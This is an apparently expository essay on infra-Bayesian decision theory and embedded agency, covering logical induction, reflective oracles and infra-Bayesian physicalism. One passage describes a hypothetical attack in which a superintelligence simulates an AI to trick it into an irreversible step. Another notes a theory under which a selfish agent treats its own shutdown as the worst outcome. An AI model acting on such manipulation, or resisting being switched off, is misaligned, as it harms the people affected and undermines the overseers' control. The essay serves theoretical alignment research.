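Demski and Garrabrant sort the difficulties of embedded agency into decision theory, world-models, building successors, and conflict among an agent's own parts. Infra-Bayesianism has theorems about the first two but very little about the others. The program that Aryal and colleagues built also falls well short of what Demski and Garrabrant ask for, because nothing in its world can damage, copy or switch off the channels through which it reads observations and sends actions.

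### A world too large to model

Infra-Bayesian theory is strongest in removing realizability as an assumption about what the agent knows. Its regret theorems require only that some hypothesis correctly describe a property of the environment.

Infra-Bayesianism largely solves this difficulty as a learning problem, but how to do the computation efficiently is still mostly an open question. The theorems don't account for computing time, and so far only a narrow class of bandits has an efficient algorithm.

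Demski and Garrabrant also ask what happens to an agent's goals when its concepts change. An agent that wants paperclips may discover that the world consists of quantum fields, and it then has to work out which arrangements of fields count as paperclips. A standard infra-Bayesian agent never faces this question, but only because its utility depends solely on its own actions and observations.

### Predictors and copies

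Gelb's theorem covers a predictor in a repeated, pseudocausal problem. The same model can also handle a copy of the agent, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, if a modeller writes the copy into the environment. Nothing comparable exists for several infra-Bayesian agents that have to learn about one another. Each agent keeps its own guarantee, but it may be guaranteed no more than it would get against a hostile opponent. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she didn't yet have a good solution for such cases.

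Reflective oracles, introduced by Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano in 2015, do better on this point. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may also consult the oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it outputs 1 more than half the time and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Always answering yes would be wrong, as would always answering no. The oracle instead picks yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the definition permits either answer when the probability is exactly p. There is an oracle that is consistent about all such programs, which resolves the paradox of an agent that predicts its own action and then defies the prediction.

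Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used the device in 2016 to find a class of policies with a grain of truth. The class contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over the class itself, so Bayesian agents can include one another's policies among their hypotheses. These agents may still act badly in an unknown environment, because a bad prior can stop them from exploring. Agents that use Thompson sampling converge to approximate Nash equilibria, in which no agent could gain much by changing its strategy alone. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor added that Bayesian players of a known repeated game learn to predict one another's play.

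This approach restores realizability, whereas infra-Bayesianism does without it. The agents need a shared oracle that no computer can implement exactly. A program can approximate one ever more closely, but it can't determine how close the approximation is. The agents also reason causally. In the one-shot games of the 2015 work, each agent holds the others' strategies fixed and plays its part in a Nash equilibrium, so twins in the prisoner's dilemma both defect and get $1,000 each. Infra-Bayesian twins get $1,000,000 each, provided someone has told them that they are twins.

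### Actions the agent will not take

An agent that knows its own source code may be able to prove what it will do, and anything follows from the assumption that it does something else. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent looks for a proof of what each choice would yield and takes the better one. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing, it takes the $5. The statement about the $10 is then true, because an if-then statement with a false condition is always true. Löb's theorem shows that an agent of this kind can really find such a proof, even though the reasoning looks circular.

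An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't search for such proofs. It evaluates taking the $10 by updating its beliefs on the supposition that it does so, as in Appel's translation of third-person hypotheses.

As in the cosmic ray problem, this works only if the agent's beliefs leave its own action open. An agent that was certain it would take the $5 would prefer even a $1 bill, because taking the $1 would contradict its beliefs, and it counts a contradiction as the best possible outcome. In the discussion under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy therefore requires the agent to have Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour.

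This construction depends on a condition that seems reasonable for an agent that is still deliberating, but less reasonable for one that can read its own code and work out the answer.

### Facts the agent has not worked out

Someone who knows what π is may not know its millionth digit. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this ignorance, because it assigns probability one to everything that follows from what the agent already accepts.

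Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is the most developed answer. It treats a degree of belief as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if a mathematical statement is true. Traders, which are programs that run reasonably fast, buy and sell at these prices. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits. The paper gives an algorithm that produces such prices and proves that they settle down and, in the limit, respect the laws of logic. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach $1 about as fast as the program lists them, even when the proofs take far longer to write out. If no fast program can find a pattern in a sequence of digits, the price of a ticket on the next digit being 7 approaches 10 cents.

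An infra-Bayesian agent that leaves an unknown digit entirely to Murphy values that ticket at zero. It could instead give weight to the hypothesis that unseen digits behave like random ones, and learn from the digits it has seen. But the designer has to choose the hypotheses and weights, whereas logical induction has an algorithm for setting the prices.

Kosoy's own proposal, which she calls Turing reinforcement learning, gives the agent a computer on which it can run any program and observe the output. She told Filan that if running a program carries no penalty, the agent should lose no more than if it had known the output from the start. She described this as a bound one could prove, but the published article doesn't contain it.

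Logical induction doesn't tell an agent how to act. An agent could use the market's prices to predict what will happen if it takes the $10, but bets on that outcome are void if it takes the $5. If it always takes the $5, no trader ever profits from correcting a false belief that taking the $10 leads to disaster. Infra-Bayesianism can evaluate choices the agent won't make, but it lacks logical induction's ability to assign probabilities to unproved theorems.

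### Successors and inner parts

An agent that builds a cleverer successor can't predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would be just as clever. It needs reasons to trust the successor that don't depend on an exact model. A credal set could supply some, because it lets the agent hypothesize that the successor will perform at least to a certain standard while assuming the worst about the details. Kosoy told Filan that questions of self-improvement could at first be studied with an infra-Bayesian agent and a computer. There is no theorem on when such an agent should trust what it builds.

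The update rule removes one motive for self-modification. A dynamically consistent agent doesn't need to bind its later self to its plan, because its later self will agree with the plan. This gain is modest and assumes that the program stays intact. If someone rewrites the code, the agent's later actions no longer come from its policy. The update rule also doesn't address how to give a successor the right goals.

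Infra-Bayesianism is further from solving the problem of parts of an agent having their own goals. Demski and Garrabrant worry that a powerful search inside an agent may produce something that pursues a different goal. The formalism treats the agent as a single maximisation over policies, so it has no inner parts whose goals could conflict.

The literature describes a related problem, in which the aims belong to an agent inside a hypothesis. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel imagine a superintelligent agent called Mu in a hypothetical universe. Mu wants to influence our universe, so it simulates the situation of an AI called Kappa. Kappa can't tell whether it is in the real world or the simulation, and Mu can make the simulation the simpler explanation of what Kappa sees. Once Kappa is convinced that it is in the simulation, the simulation departs from reality at a moment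 Mu has chosen, and Kappa takes an irreversible step in Mu's favour. The attack threatens only very capable agents, because it requires Kappa to understand Mu's motives in some detail.

### What still stands outside the world

Kappa is exposed because its hypotheses, like those of every agent so far, are about its own observations. Each of these agents has fixed lists of actions and observations, its utility is a function of its history, and its policy keeps operating however the world changes. Even the belief functions that respond to the policy take it as an input from outside. The theory allows the environment to depend on the agent's policy, but it still treats the agent as separate from the environment.

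Kosoy and Appel list problems caused by separating the agent from its environment. The laws of physics don't specify what a particular camera records, so the agent can't use them as a hypothesis until it adds "bridge rules" that translate physical states into its observations. These rules may take longer to write down than the laws. A long description causes a Bayesian predictor to make only a limited number of mistakes, but it may do far more harm to an agent that has to act. If a reward depends on entering the right n-digit password, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with n. A password of twenty binary digits has about a million possibilities.

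Bridge rules also allow silly hypotheses to have short descriptions. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. "When all the pixels are black, a constant of nature changes" is a short addition to a hypothesis about pixels, so the agent must take it fairly seriously. The same idea would be extremely contrived in a description of the physical world, because it would have to single out one camera among all the objects there are.

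An agent that takes its own existence for granted also can't ask where it came from. We believe in evolution partly because it explains why we exist, and we then use it to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. The agent lacks this reason to believe in evolution because it doesn't treat its existence as something to explain.

### Looking for oneself in the physics

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy has since renamed formal computational realism, starts from a description of the whole world. A hypothesis is a joint belief, expressed as a supracontribution, about the state of the physical universe and the output of every program the agent might care about. Each hypothesis may describe physics in its own terms, such as particles, fields or everyday objects.

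The agent then has to determine which programs the universe is running. It does this with the "bridge transform", which is based on the idea that a program is running if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with the multiplication 7 × 9. If a working calculator displays the product, a world with 63 on the display is compatible with only one answer, so the computation is running. If nothing depends on the product, the same physical world is compatible with every answer, and the agent has no reason to think that the computation is running.

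In an intermediate case, a lamp might light with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions share 0.3 of their probability. Kosoy and Appel prove that the chance that the program is not running is then at most 0.3.

The agent uses the same test to find itself. Its source code is a program that takes a history and returns an action, and such a program can always be written to have access to its own code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room, the agent supposes first that its code responds to a red room by raising the left hand, and then that it responds by raising the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe is running the agent on the input "red room". The number of copies of the agent makes no difference. Kosoy asked Filan whether a computer that performs every step twice, to guard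 against errors, contains one copy of an AI or two, and concluded that the question has no good answer.

Knightian uncertainty is essential here because a program's output must be left open before one can ask what depends on it. According to Kosoy, if the hypothesis were a single probability distribution, the transform would imply that almost every program is always running.

Utility, which Kosoy and Appel write as a loss, depends on which programs are running and what they output. A selfish agent cares about the inputs on which the universe runs the agent's code. An agent that wants paperclips cares about whether the universe runs a model of physics that contains many of them, so it values simulated paperclips as much as physical ones. Its goal no longer refers to its camera. The goal also survives a change of physical theory because it never referred to the fundamental constituents.

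A predictor's simulation of the agent now counts as one more run of the agent's code. Kosoy and Appel make the agent responsible for a run only when the universe has also run its code on every earlier stage of the history the agent remembers. If the agent were responsible for every run, it could never trust its memory, since someone might be simulating it with false memories.

Kosoy and Appel also compare the new theory with the old one and find that, for causal hypotheses, the physicalist loss equals the ordinary one as long as nothing simulates the agent on a history that doesn't occur. That condition excludes exactly the predictors that matter in the decision problems. A selfish agent may count a simulated loss as its own, so the results for XOR blackmail or counterfactual mugging don't carry over automatically. Kosoy and Appel suggest that a simulation which Omega switches off would count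 as a copy with the worst possible ending, and could be ignored because only the best-off copy matters, but they leave this for later work.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* claims that physicalism handles embedded agency "by default", since the machine that houses the agent is just another part of the universe. Physicalism does describe the agent's situation correctly, which is a real advance, but the claim overstates how much of the whole problem this solves. The agent's code still has a fixed set of inputs and outputs. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 article also assumes finitely many programs, a finite lifetime and a reliable computer, and it proves no bound on the agent's losses. Kosoy has since described what learning should mean for such an agent. Because of traps, she doesn't require the agent to learn about the physical world in general, only to learn the results of computations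 by running thought experiments before it acts. She doesn't offer an algorithm that achieves this.

### The agent that can never wish a program away

In the 2021 version, the agent's loss can only fall as more programs run. Kosoy and Appel call this consequence odd and name it the monotonicity principle. It arises because a physical description may always turn out to be a coarse summary of something finer, whose details may be running further programs. The bridge transform therefore lets Murphy add running programs freely, so the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't. Since the agent plans for the worst, it gains nothing by trying to prevent a program from running.

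Suppose the universe may run either, both or neither of two programs, one of a person in agony and one of a child enjoying an ice cream. A designer chooses the losses in the middle column. Murphy can add programs, so each loss becomes the largest one in that row or in any row with the same programs running plus others.

| What is running | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
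| Agony only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ice cream only | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The designer would rather have neither than both, but the agent would rather have both and would give up nothing to spare the person in agony. For a selfish agent, the same principle makes death the worst possible outcome, which is a problem because people may want to switch the agent off.

A critic of the theory argued in 2023 that the trouble isn't peculiar to physicalism. Suppose an agent thinks that a second, identical instance of some suffering adds little to the badness of the first. Murphy can fill every unobserved part of the universe, even the insides of quarks, with copies of that suffering, so one more instance hardly matters. Murphy won't do the same with ice cream, so each ice cream counts in full. A Bayesian who is unsure what quarks contain keeps her ordinary preferences, because she has no reason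 to expect more suffering than ice cream there.

Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because hypotheses then behave well when the agent moves to a finer description, a property she conjectures is important for learning. An ordinary infra-Bayesian hypothesis can exclude the agony inside quarks. She therefore answers the claim about infra-Bayesianism in general but concedes the point about physicalism. In an earlier review of the 2021 article, she called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

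She and Appel had also argued that the damage might be small in practice. If the agent's loss attaches to whole worlds instead of separate people, the agent can prefer a world without agony to one with it. The agent goes wrong when the only alternative to a bad world is nothing, or when it creates several disconnected worlds and judges them all by the best one. An AI that served several users might give each a private world and overlook a mistreated copy of Bob in Alice's. The critic rejects this defence, which does depend on the agent always having something better to create.

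The 2025 article removes the principle by changing the transform. Murphy keeps only those options from the old version in which as few programs as possible are running, so a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason for it to. The agent can then act on the middle column of the table. The article proves that the new transform always yields a legitimate hypothesis, and that applying it again changes nothing.

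In 2021 Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair and expected it to harm learning, because a finer description can reveal programs that the coarser one had ruled out. Kosoy now prefers the new version but thinks the old principle still holds for what an agent can learn. The agent can find out that a program is running, but it can't become confident that one isn't. An agent that wants to prevent agony can therefore act as if there is none where it has no reason to suspect any, but a guarantee for its policy can't depend on the agent having learned that there is none.
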